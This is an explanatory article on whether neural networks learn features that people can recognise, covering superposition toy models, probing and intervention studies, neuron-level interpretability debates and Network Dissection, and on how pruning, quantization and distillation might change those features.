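# Human-recognisable features in neural networks, and what model compression does to them

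## What it means for a network to learn features people can recognise

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights. An automatic training procedure adjusts the weights until the program performs a task well, and nobody specifies what the intermediate steps of the calculation should stand for. Interpretability research studies those steps, often by looking for places inside a network that match something people already have a word for, such as a dog, stripes or text in French. Model compression is a separate and more practical field, in which engineers shrink networks so that they need less memory and computing power. Compression is relevant to interpretability because it changes a network's insides, which could make them match human concepts better or worse.

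### Layers, units and activations

A network consists of layers of units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative sums with zero. For example, if a unit has the weights 0.91, −0.06, 0.38 and 0.07 and receives the inputs 1, 2, 1 and 3, its sum is 0.91 − 0.12 + 0.38 + 0.21 = 1.38. This function leaves positive sums unchanged, so the unit's output, called its activation, is also 1.38. The activations of all the units in a layer form a list of numbers, or vector, that later layers compute with.

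VGG-16 is an image classifier with 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. A convolutional unit applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so its activation is a map with one number per position. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examined a copy of VGG-16 trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Among the 512 units in the last convolutional layer, unit 150 was most active on airplanes, although the training data had no airplane label, only scene names such as "airfield" and "hangar". On a different photograph collection, a threshold on the unit's peak activation distinguished airliners and warplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

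The language example is Pythia, a family of language models. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. Pythia models are transformers. Their attention layers move information between tokens, and their multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process each token separately. Every layer adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, that later layers read. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (a network's adjustable numbers, nearly all of them weights). They found MLP units that are active almost only on French text.

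### Features, concepts and directions

From here on, "concept" means a category or property that people recognise and can name, and "feature" means a property of the input that a network represents, whether or not it matches a concept. Researchers define these terms differently. Gurnee and colleagues reserve "feature" for properties that most humans would recognise. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), allows for concepts that have no human name, and requires a feature to influence the model's behaviour as well as predict the concept.

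A feature need not sit in a single unit. Suppose a layer has two units and the feature "French" lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8). To measure how strongly the feature is present, one multiplies each activation by the matching number and adds. The activations (3, 4) give 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, and the activations (4, −3) give 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. Someone watching only the first unit would get this backwards, since its activation is higher in the case where the feature is absent. A single unit is the special case in which the direction is (1, 0) or (0, 1). Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, write the general idea as

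x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where x is the layer's activation vector, b is a constant vector, each d is the direction of one feature, and each f is the strength of that feature on the input in question.

A single unit is more likely to correspond to a feature in some parts of a network than in others. Inside an MLP layer, the activation function acts on each unit separately, which gives the individual units a special status, known as a privileged basis. Nothing in the residual stream singles out its coordinates in this way, so there is little reason to expect a feature to line up with one of them.

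Many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things that people see as unrelated. A unit that responds to only one thing is monosemantic. Bricken and colleagues describe a unit in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. A unit in their own small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than a layer has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

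Polysemantic units can together represent a single recognisable feature. Gurnee and colleagues found three units in one Pythia layer that all respond to the phrase "social security" and to many unrelated word sequences. The sum of their activations separates the phrase almost perfectly from everything else they tested.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Saying that a network "has learned" a concept can mean that the concept can be read from its activations, that a single unit or direction represents it, or that the network uses it to produce its output. Each of these can be true without the others.

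Readability is the easiest to establish. The researcher collects inputs with and without the concept, records the activations, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to distinguish them. High accuracy on new examples means that the information is present. However, a flexible probe may have learned the task with little help from the network, so Barez and colleagues recommend a control task, in which the same kind of probe learns randomly assigned labels. If a probe scored 95% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones, the researcher would learn little about the network. Even a well-controlled result is a correlation. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that the probe is a separate model, so its success doesn't show whether the original network ever uses the property.

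To show that one unit carries a concept, researchers need to know how often the unit is active when the concept is absent and how often it is inactive when the concept is present. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with probes restricted to k units, where setting k = 1 tests a single unit. Their results show that such tests can mislead. One unit looked like a detector for the titles of scientific papers, scoring above 0.95 on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. But paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and the rest fell on section headings, which are rare in a random sample of text. Looking only at the inputs that activate a unit most strongly is even riskier, because a polysemantic unit's top twenty examples may all be of one kind. Gurnee and colleagues think their French unit is monosemantic but do not regard this as proved. It also responds to French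 names in English text, and ruling out a second, very rare trigger would require searching billions of tokens.

Researchers still disagree about whether to look for features in single units or in other directions, but recent evidence has strengthened the case for units. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 200 MLP units were enough to reproduce almost completely how the language model Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. That is as compact as a description based on sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a long learned list. Earlier comparisons made units look much worse because they used the layer's output after it had mixed the units together, which makes the set of parts needed about a hundred times larger.

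Showing that a network uses a concept requires changing its activations and checking whether the output changes. Bau and colleagues set units of VGG-16 to zero and measured how well the network still told ski resorts from other scenes. Removing four units out of 512, ones that detect snow, mountains, houses and trees, cut accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the 20 most important units cut it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while accuracy over all 365 scenes barely changed. Setting one French unit to zero raised the prediction error on French text by 8% in the Pythia model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in the one with 6.9 billion.

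A probe can detect information that a network does not use and miss information that it does. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count black shapes. Such a network cuts the image into patches and gathers its answer in one extra token, the CLS token. Huang and Chang copied activations from the run on one image into the run on another, a technique known as activation patching. In the middle layers, a probe could read the count from the CLS token with more than 90% accuracy, but swapping that token did not change the answer. Swapping a patch that contained shapes in those layers could change the answer from "one" to "two", although probes recovered the count from such patches poorly. In the final layers, probes could easily read the count from the same patches, but swapping them no longer affected the answer. These results come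 from a small model and artificial images.

The same gap appears in a larger language model. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe that reads truth from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and broke it down into sparse autoencoder features. They ranked the features by how closely they align with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's True/False answer is to them. The two top-16 lists had two features in common. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both measures flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high only on alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The probe's direction was therefore relevant to the answers, but most of the features closest to it were not the ones that affected the answers most.

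Interventions have weaknesses too. According to *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024), earlier attempts to erase a property sometimes left it recoverable, and sometimes most of their effect came from damage to related properties. A null result is also hard to interpret, because a network may hold the same information in several places. The 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model could mean that the French unit matters little there, or that other units serve the same function.

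### Finding features and building them in

Unit 150 and the French units formed without anyone designing them, and researchers found them afterwards. Researchers can instead change training so that recognisable features form. Barez and colleagues distinguish two ways of doing this. A concept bottleneck model must first predict a list of named concepts, then compute its answer from those predictions. Other methods name no concepts and restrict the network's structure, for instance by keeping most weights at zero, in the hope that the features that form will be easier to interpret.

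A concept bottleneck can only contain concepts that somebody thought to list, so the network is less accurate if the list leaves out something the task needs. Some later designs recover the accuracy by letting extra, unnamed information through, which weakens the claim that the named concepts explain the answer. Structural restrictions let the network learn features nobody anticipated, but researchers must then work out what those features are. Searching a trained network does not reduce its accuracy, but it may reveal few features that people can name.

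### Pruning, quantization and distillation

Pruning removes parts of a network. The finest-grained method sets individual weights to zero, usually those smallest in magnitude. The unit described earlier, with weights 0.91, −0.06, 0.38 and 0.07, would lose its second and fourth weights, and its sum on the same inputs would fall from 1.38 to 1.29. Engineers usually then train the network further to recover lost accuracy. Pruning can also delete whole units. Deleting a unit with four incoming and three outgoing connections removes seven weights at once, including any large ones.

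Quantization keeps every weight but stores it less precisely. With 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values, for example −0.6 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. The four weights become 0.9, −0.1, 0.4 and 0.1, and the sum becomes 1.4. Storing them takes 16 bits instead of the 128 needed at the common precision of 32 bits per weight.

Distillation trains a new, smaller network to imitate the outputs of a larger one. Given a photograph of a husky, the large network might assign a probability of 0.70 to "dog", 0.25 to "wolf" and 0.05 to "cat". The small network learns to reproduce these probabilities, which carry more information than the label "dog" alone. Basic distillation makes no reference to the large network's internal units.

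### Four senses of size

These methods shrink different things. A network with 100 inputs, one layer of 10 units between input and output, and 10 outputs has 100 × 10 + 10 × 10 = 1,100 weights. The table ignores its few other parameters.

| Network | Total parameters | Nonzero weights | Units in the middle layer | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,100 | 1,100 | 10 | 32 |
| Half the single weights pruned | 1,100 | 550 | 10 | 32 |
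| Half the units pruned | 550 | 550 | 5 | 32 |
| Quantized to 4 bits | 1,100 | 1,100 | 10 | 4 |
| Distilled into 5 units | 550 | 550 | 5 | 32 |
| Ten times wider, 90% of weights zero | 11,000 | 1,100 | 100 | 32 |

The network in the last row is wide and very sparse, with ten times as many units as the original but the same number of nonzero weights. Whether it is "bigger" depends on which of these one counts. Papers on pruning, such as *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (Frankle and Bau, 2019), add to the confusion by counting only nonzero weights as "parameters". A finding that small networks have clearer features could therefore concern networks with few units or networks with many units but few connections, which are nearly opposite designs.

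Whether pruning makes a network's circuits simpler can depend on what is counted. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) pruned individual weights from vision transformers and extracted a circuit for each of 100 image classes. A circuit here is a small set of internal parts sufficient to reproduce the network's decision about that class. With 90% of the weights removed, the circuits contained about a ninth as many weights as those of the dense model, in which nearly all weights are nonzero. However, they contained slightly more activations, which are what a person would have to interpret.

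### What compression could do to recognisable features

Compression might make features clearer, make them more obscure or leave them unchanged, and Frankle and Bau offer a reason for each. Surplus weights may hide a simpler function, so that removing them makes the important parts easier to see. Alternatively, a large network may have room to represent many concepts separately enough to be detected, while a smaller one may have to pack them together. Or the weights a network can lose without becoming less accurate may never have contributed to its recognisable features.

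Which outcome is more plausible depends on the compression method. Pruning single weights leaves every unit in place, so it does not by itself force concepts to share units. Deleting units might, unless the deleted units were idle. If they were, the number of recognisable features stays the same and their share rises, for example from 20% (100 of 512 units) to 39% (100 of 256). Quantization keeps all units and connections but shifts every activation a little, which could make features with similar directions harder to tell apart. Distillation constrains the inside of the network least, since a small model can match the large one's answers without having any counterpart of unit 150.

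## Theoretical arguments about network size and nameable features

The usual argument for expecting small networks to have less recognisable features is based on superposition. A layer with too few dimensions for all the useful features must overlap some of them or leave them out. The prediction for a compressed network depends on how rare the features are and how the network was compressed.

### A network small enough to analyse

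Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied the problem in very small networks with artificial data. The input x is a list of n numbers, and each number stands for one feature, such as "floppy ear" in an image. The researchers generate the inputs themselves, so they know exactly what the features are, which nobody knows for a real network. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the n numbers into a shorter list h of m numbers and then tries to rebuild the original:

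h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of weights with m rows and n columns, and column i is the direction that stores feature i. Wᵀ is the same table turned on its side, so the network reads each feature along the direction in which it wrote it. The bias b adds a constant to each output, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. Training minimises the error

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

summed over all features and examples. The importance Iᵢ sets how much a mistake about feature i costs.

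Without the ReLU, storing more than m features never helps the network, because the errors from overlapping directions outweigh the benefit. It keeps the m most important features and discards the rest. The ReLU removes some of these errors, so storing more features can help. Suppose two features share a single dimension, one stored as +1 and the other as −1. If the first has the value 0.9 and the second is absent, then h = 0.9, and the outputs are 0.9 and 0, because the ReLU turns −0.9 into zero. The outputs are wrong only when both features are present. With values of 0.9 and 0.4, for example, h is 0.5 and the outputs are 0.5 and 0. If each feature is present in one input in a hundred, independently of the other, both are present in one input in ten thousand.

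Rare features can therefore share dimensions with little interference. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 20 features and 5 dimensions, in which each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. When all features were always present, the networks stored only the five most important. As the features became rarer, the networks stored more of them, at first by pairing less important features in opposite directions, while the most important features kept their own dimensions for longer. In a smaller case with two features and one dimension, as importance and rarity varied, the best arrangement switched abruptly between leaving a feature out, having it share the dimension and giving it the whole dimension.

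### Five features in a plane

Five features can be represented in two dimensions by arrows of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart like the corners of a regular pentagon. The overlap between two arrows is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.309 for neighbours and −0.809 for arrows 144 degrees apart. Setting every bias to −0.309 exactly cancels the overlap between neighbours.

If feature 1 is 1 and the others are 0, the output for feature 1 is 1 − 0.309 = 0.691. The outputs for its neighbours, features 2 and 5, are 0.309 − 0.309 = 0. The values for features 3 and 4 are negative before the ReLU, which sets them to 0. Only feature 1 is therefore active in the output, though somewhat weaker than in the input.

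| Features present | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When two neighbouring features are present together, each raises the other's output and both come out perfectly. When features 1 and 3 are present together, each has an output of 1 − 0.809 − 0.309 = −0.118, which becomes zero. Feature 2 is absent, but it lies between them and overlaps with both, so its output is 0.309 + 0.309 − 0.309 = 0.309. A better way of reading the layer would not help, because the arrows for features 1 and 3 add up to an arrow of length 0.618 that points exactly along feature 2. The layer therefore holds the same two numbers as it would if feature 2 alone were present with a value of 0.618.

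Elhage and colleagues obtained pentagons when they trained a network on five equally important features, each present 5% of the time. The arrows in the trained network were longer than 1, which makes up for the bias. Stretching them to a length of about 1.2 and lowering the bias to −0.447 restores a lone feature to exactly 1. But features 1 and 3 still vanish when they occur together, and the false output for feature 2 rises to 0.447.

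The pentagon is worth these collisions only if they are rare enough. Suppose each feature has the value 1 with probability p and is otherwise 0. An alternative to the pentagon is to store two features perfectly and output the average value, p, for the other three. At p = 0.05, the average squared error is about 0.14 for this alternative and 0.044 for the unstretched pentagon. At p = 0.5, the pentagon does worse, with an error of 1.47 compared with 0.75.

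Elhage and colleagues also measured how much of the layer's capacity each feature receives:

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Wᵢ is the arrow for feature i, Ŵᵢ is that arrow scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. A feature with its own dimension scores 1, and each member of an opposite pair scores 1/2. In the pentagon, each feature scores 1/(1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655) = 2/5, and the five scores add up to 2, the number of dimensions available. When the researchers trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the scores clustered at fractions such as 2/3, 1/2 and 2/5, each corresponding to a regular shape. They thought there was a good chance that this regularity is partly specific to the toy model.

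### What this predicts for compressed networks

In the toy model, a narrower layer is expected to pack its features more tightly when the larger network had room to spare, as when five features move from five dimensions into two. But when features are equally important and far outnumber the dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that doubling the dimensions doubles the number of features stored. The share of a dimension that each feature receives depends on how rare the features are. If that share is 1/2, 30 dimensions hold 60 features and 15 dimensions hold 30, so the narrower network stores fewer features but packs them no more tightly.

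Deleting units from a trained network does more damage than training a narrow one, because the feature directions are already fixed. If feature 1 points along the horizontal axis of the pentagon, deleting the vertical coordinate leaves features 3 and 4 both at −0.809 and features 2 and 5 both at 0.309. Later layers can then no longer tell 3 from 4, or 2 from 5. Further training could rearrange the directions, but only within the one remaining dimension.

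A wide network with few nonzero weights can avoid interference altogether. With five units, each feature can have its own, so W needs only five nonzero weights, compared with nine in the pentagon. But pruning an existing network need not lead to this arrangement. The two smallest nonzero weights in the pentagon are the horizontal coordinates of features 2 and 5, both 0.309. Setting them to zero removes feature 1's overlap with features 2 and 5, but raises the overlap between features 2 and 3 from 0.309 to 0.559. Feature 3 on its own now produces a false output of 0.25 for feature 2. The toy model therefore gives a reason to train wide networks with sparse weights from the start, but a much weaker reason to expect clearer features after ordinary pruning.

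Lowering the precision of the weights rounds the pentagon's coordinates. Rounding them to the nearest multiple of 0.25 does almost no harm, and the largest false output from a single feature is below 0.004. Rounding to multiples of 0.5 turns features 3 and 4 into (−1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5), whose overlap is 0.75, so either one alone produces a false output of 0.44 for the other. Features with dedicated units lose nothing in either case, because their weights are 0 and 1. Quantization should therefore damage overlapping features first, and fairly suddenly, once the rounding errors exceed what the bias can offset.

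### Where the step to real networks is unproved

These predictions come from a network whose only task is to copy its input, whereas real layers also have to compute something new. Elhage and colleagues showed that a small network can calculate the absolute values of many features while they remain in superposition, but they called it very unclear what generalises from their models to real ones. Their main experiments also use features that occur independently of one another, but in photographs, fur and ears tend to occur together. When features occur together, the toy network stores them at right angles if possible, puts them side by side if not, and merges them into one combined feature if there is still too little room.

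The basic toy model also can't be used to study individual units. Rotating all the directions in the hidden layer changes what every unit responds to but leaves the output unchanged, because a rotation O gives (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW. To study units, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer, which singles out the units' own directions. With ten features and five units, most units then represented one feature when features were common and several when features were rare, and some networks contained both types of unit. However, they noted that the extra ReLU doesn't benefit this version and that training leads the model to bypass it wherever possible, which makes the model a poor stand-in for a real MLP layer.

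*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) raises a more basic doubt about whether features are directions. Hewitt constructed a single steering vector, which researchers add to a language model's activations to change its behaviour, that steers a model toward four different tasks when added at four different strengths. In the toy model, lengthening a vector only means more of the same feature. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steer toward one task but whose sum steers toward an unrelated one. Hewitt produced these vectors by optimisation, so they show how a network can respond to a direction, but not how it normally stores information.

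### Interference between connections

Superposition should affect a network's connections as well as its activations. The parts of a transformer influence one another through the residual stream. If the direction one part writes to overlaps with the direction another reads from only because there are too few dimensions to keep them separate, the two parts are connected even though the connection serves no purpose. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied such accidental connections in an artificial setting in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. The overlap of 0.309 between neighbours in the pentagon is one example.

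Turner, Wu and Batson then found them in a transformer trained on real text (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, 2026). The model has one layer and 2.9 million parameters, and it has to connect 4,096 possible tokens through a residual stream of 256 dimensions. The researchers calculated the strength of every direct connection between tokens, positions, features and predictions, about 331 million in all. They call these strengths virtual weights because the model does not store them individually. Each one is a product of many stored weights.

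One example comes from the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", in which the model has to predict a final "E" after the token "IN". The strongest direct connection from "IN" to any prediction leads to "utions". "INutions" never occurs in the training text, so whenever the connection affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. The connection persists because it rarely matters. Other parts of the model strongly suppress "utions", and the connection's effect on the output is about a thousand times smaller than that of the most influential connections from the same token. A poor method of extracting features cannot explain this connection, because it doesn't pass through any MLP units.

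Turner and colleagues ranked all the virtual weights by their effect on the output and removed the least influential. Removing 70% raised the prediction error by about 0.01 nats, equivalent to a 1% rise in perplexity, the standard measure of how badly a language model predicts text. Removing 85% raised perplexity by about 7%. Ranking by size worked much worse, because some large virtual weights were useless and some small ones were important. The remaining connections did not form the simple, readable set the team had hoped for. In a random sample of virtual weights, 48% improved the predictions on average, which implies that tens of millions would be left to interpret. The researchers suspect that describing the model in terms of different features would give a shorter list.

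This is direct evidence that harmful connections form in a trained language model. However, the model was very small, and its training stopped while its predictions were still improving, so longer training might have removed some of these connections. The result also gives little support to the hope that compression will remove such connections. Deleting one virtual weight does not correspond to deleting any stored weight. The researchers could separate useful from accidental connections only by expanding the model about a hundredfold, and when they pruned the expanded version back to roughly the original number of parameters, it performed far worse than the original.

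### Whether data determine the concepts

Even with ample room and no interference, a network need not learn the features people use. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello and colleagues (2019) studied methods that try to recover the independent factors behind a set of data without labels. They proved that for any set of two or more independent, continuous factors, there are infinitely many alternative sets that fit the data equally well and in which every new factor depends on all the old ones.

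Two factors with bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions are enough to see why. Suppose pictures of lamps differ only in size s and brightness r, which vary independently around an average of 0 with a variance of 1. Now define two other quantities:

u = (s + r)/√2

v = (s − r)/√2

A large, dim lamp with s = 1 and r = −1 has u = 0 and v = 1.41. Few people would have a word for u or v. But a scatter plot of s against r is a round cloud, which looks the same when turned by 45 degrees. So u and v are also independent and bell-shaped with a variance of 1, and s and r can be calculated from them. No number of unlabelled pictures would show that the lamps vary in size and brightness rather than in u and v.

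The same argument applies to a network's activations. If z = Gc, where c contains the two factors and G is a table of weights, then z has a Gaussian distribution with covariance GGᵀ. Replacing c with its rotated version Rc and G with GRᵀ gives the same activations and the same covariance, since GRᵀRGᵀ = GGᵀ. Locatello and colleagues extend this to other continuous distributions by transforming each factor so that it has a Gaussian distribution, rotating the factors, and then reversing the transformation.

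Under the theorem, networks can still find human concepts, but only with help from something besides the unlabelled data, such as labels or restrictions on the method. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) gives a general way to check whether a set of restrictions is enough. It treats concepts as hidden quantities that generate the activations, and separates assumptions about how the concepts are distributed from assumptions about how they mix to form activations. Each group of assumptions permits certain changes of variables. If the only changes that both groups permit are trivial, such as reordering the concepts, then the data determine the concepts. In the Gaussian example, both groups permit rotation, so the data do not determine the concepts.

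Squires and Ravikumar use their framework to recover several known results in which the restrictions suffice. Independent component analysis assumes that the factors mix by weighted addition and that at most one of them is Gaussian. If size and brightness each varied evenly and independently between −1 and 1, their scatter plot would be a square. Turning the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, whose horizontal and vertical coordinates are not independent, so those axes must be wrong. Dictionary learning assumes that each input contains only a few concepts. Inputs that contain a single concept then lie along a line, and the correct axes can be found from these lines. Sparse autoencoders rely on a similar assumption. In mixture models, the hidden concept is a category, and each category has its own distribution of activations.

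Sparse weights can also break the tie. If two units each read a different factor, two of the four weights are nonzero. Rotating the factors by 45 degrees makes all four nonzero, so a training method that penalises nonzero weights would favour the unrotated version. This is a possible theoretical justification for the weight-sparse transformers that researchers have trained in search of readable circuits.

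All of these guarantees concern uniqueness, and a unique answer can still be one that nobody has a word for. They also hold only if their assumptions are true, and independence is doubtful for many human concepts, since "dog" and "fur" usually occur together. Finally, they require knowing the exact distribution of the activations, which in practice would take unlimited data.

### Units that follow a pattern without a name

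If a network's features need not be ones that people recognise, a unit that looks polysemantic may be detecting a single pattern that people have never named. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues for this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) and proposes that researchers misread the evidence for superposition in early networks. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report on the essay, Cammarata now thinks that the unit in Inception v1 that responds to cats and cars detects a V shape common to both. If so, V shapes on other objects should activate it too.

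Cammarata attributes many other strange combinations to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a unit starts with one pattern and spreads to neighbouring ones during training. One unit first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained network would find the combination arbitrary. Cammarata made preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, counting each unit's positive and negative activations as separate cases. He estimates that about 90% of cases have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He acknowledges that these figures depend on what counts as one job.

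*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal version of the idea, defining a concept as a set of inputs. "Tiger" is the set of all tiger pictures. The inputs that activate a unit also form a set, whether or not people have a name for it. A unit that responds to both tigers and cars is then polysemantic relative to human vocabulary, in which tigers and cars are separate concepts.

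Their definition makes it possible to prove when units can isolate a human concept. For example, a layer might represent size on a single scale, with small objects at 1 to 2, medium ones at 4 to 5 and large ones at 8 to 9. Each unit is active on one side of a boundary, so a unit that is active above 6 isolates "large". No single unit can isolate "medium", but two can together if one is active above 3 and the other below 6, although each also responds to a second size. In general, one unit is enough if the smallest region with no dents or holes (the convex hull) around the concept's examples doesn't touch the corresponding region around everything else. Several units are enough if all other examples lie outside the region around the concept, with a gap between them and the region. Zhang and colleagues proved this for units in sparse autoencoders, but an ordinary ReLU unit has the same kind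 of boundary in its input activations.

The number of units also limits how many concepts a layer can isolate. With 100 units and one unit per concept, the maximum is 100. If a concept may use one or two units, the maximum rises to 100 + 4,950 = 5,050. Halving the layer to 50 units lowers these limits to 50 and 1,275, so it can remove about three quarters of the possible two-unit descriptions. These are upper limits, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim that training comes close to them.

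Defining concepts as sets has the drawback that any set qualifies. A unit that responds to cats, cars and academic citations has a "concept" by this definition even if the three have nothing in common. Supporting Cammarata's view therefore requires evidence that the set follows a rule. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) wrote short descriptions of units in a language model with 35 billion parameters. Given only a description, a second model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the unit. The test was fairly easy, though, because the comparison was with random text. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some units really are polysemantic.

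A unit may have a consistent effect on the output even when its inputs show no pattern. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a unit in Llama 3.1 8B that is active on a question about password-cracking software and on one about the Gospels. In both cases it adds the token "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. A description based on the inputs would miss this. In the cases they sampled, a unit added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A unit could still add different concepts on different occasions.

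According to the same news report, Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how leading models work. Hilton's figure doesn't directly contradict the estimate of 90%, because understanding how units work together takes much more than knowing what each one responds to.

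That second task is harder in larger models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many MLP units a language model must keep active on each token to limit the rise in its prediction error to 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of units needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in three other model families. The test measures how many units take part in a prediction, not whether each has a nameable job. The results suggest that a smaller model could be easier to follow even if its individual units were no clearer.

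Cammarata also disagrees with the superposition account about what happens to features in a smaller network. He retrained Inception v1 at sizes spanning a 300-fold range, with changes that help deep layers learn. In the smaller versions, a single unit responded to many kinds of car, while in the larger ones separate units responded to specific kinds. He reports no units that mixed unrelated things at any size. However, features that occur together also merge in the toy model when it lacks room to represent them separately, so coarser concepts alone don't rule out superposition. A unit that responded only to cars in a larger network but also to something unrelated in a smaller one would distinguish the two accounts.

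Both accounts may be right about different parts of a network. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that a well-trained transformer without spare capacity compresses features in its residual stream but not in its MLP units, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. This fits the evidence from language models so far. The accidental connection from "IN" to "utions" runs through the residual stream, while the evidence for clear features comes from MLP units, including the compact circuits that Arora and colleagues found. If Linsefors is right, narrowing the residual stream should increase interference even when every remaining unit keeps a recognisable role, while deleting MLP units should mainly remove the roles those units had.

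## Scoring networks against lists of labelled concepts

Cammarata's estimates rest partly on personal judgement. Researchers can rely less on such judgement by starting from a list of concepts that people have labelled in a set of inputs and measuring how closely a network's activations follow the labels. Network Dissection, linear probes and concept activation vectors, three methods from 2016 and 2017, set the pattern for much of the later work.

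### Network Dissection

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) scored every convolutional unit of an image classifier against 1,197 concepts. They merged five datasets into a collection called Broden, whose labels range from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most labels mark individual pixels, and a pixel can have several. For example, a black pixel on a cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". Texture and scene labels apply to whole images.

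For each unit, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run all the images through the network and record the unit's activation maps.
2. Find the threshold that the unit's activation exceeds at 0.5% of positions across the whole collection.
3. Enlarge each map to the resolution of the labels, interpolating between the original values. This step is necessary because a late layer's map may have only 13 × 13 positions.
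4. Highlight the pixels where the enlarged map exceeds the threshold.
5. For each concept, compare the highlighted pixels M with the labelled pixels L, adding up the counts over all images with labels of the relevant type:

IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

This ratio, intersection over union, is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. The unit receives the label of its highest-scoring concept and counts as a detector if the score is above 0.04. A layer's score is the number of different concepts its units detect, so ten units that detect dogs add only one.

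Suppose the collection contains 1,000 images of 100 × 100 pixels, or 10 million pixels in total. A unit has about 50,000 highlighted pixels. If lamps cover 60,000 pixels and 10,000 of those are highlighted, the union is 50,000 + 60,000 − 10,000 = 100,000 pixels and the IoU is 0.10. The unit is a lamp detector unless another concept scores higher. If only 3,000 pixels overlapped, the IoU would be 3,000/107,000 = 0.028, and the unit would not count as a lamp detector.

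### Counts by layer and architecture

These early studies examined leading image classifiers of the early and mid 2010s, including AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the work, gives a breakdown of the units in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. The counts below are based on human judgement, not IoU, and include a unit if raters confirmed a description that other people had written after seeing the image patches that activated it most.

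| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Units with a confirmed description | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
| – colours | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| – textures | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| – objects | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| – parts, materials and scenes | 0 | 6 | 30 | 40 | 45 |
| Network Dissection label accepted by raters | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

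Early layers mostly detect colours and textures, while late layers mostly detect objects. The last row gives the share of confirmed units whose automatic label raters also accepted. Even in layer 5, this share was well below the 91% for descriptions written by people.

In the 2020 study of VGG-16, Bau and colleagues found that the 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. The units two layers earlier matched fewer kinds of object (28) but more object parts (25).

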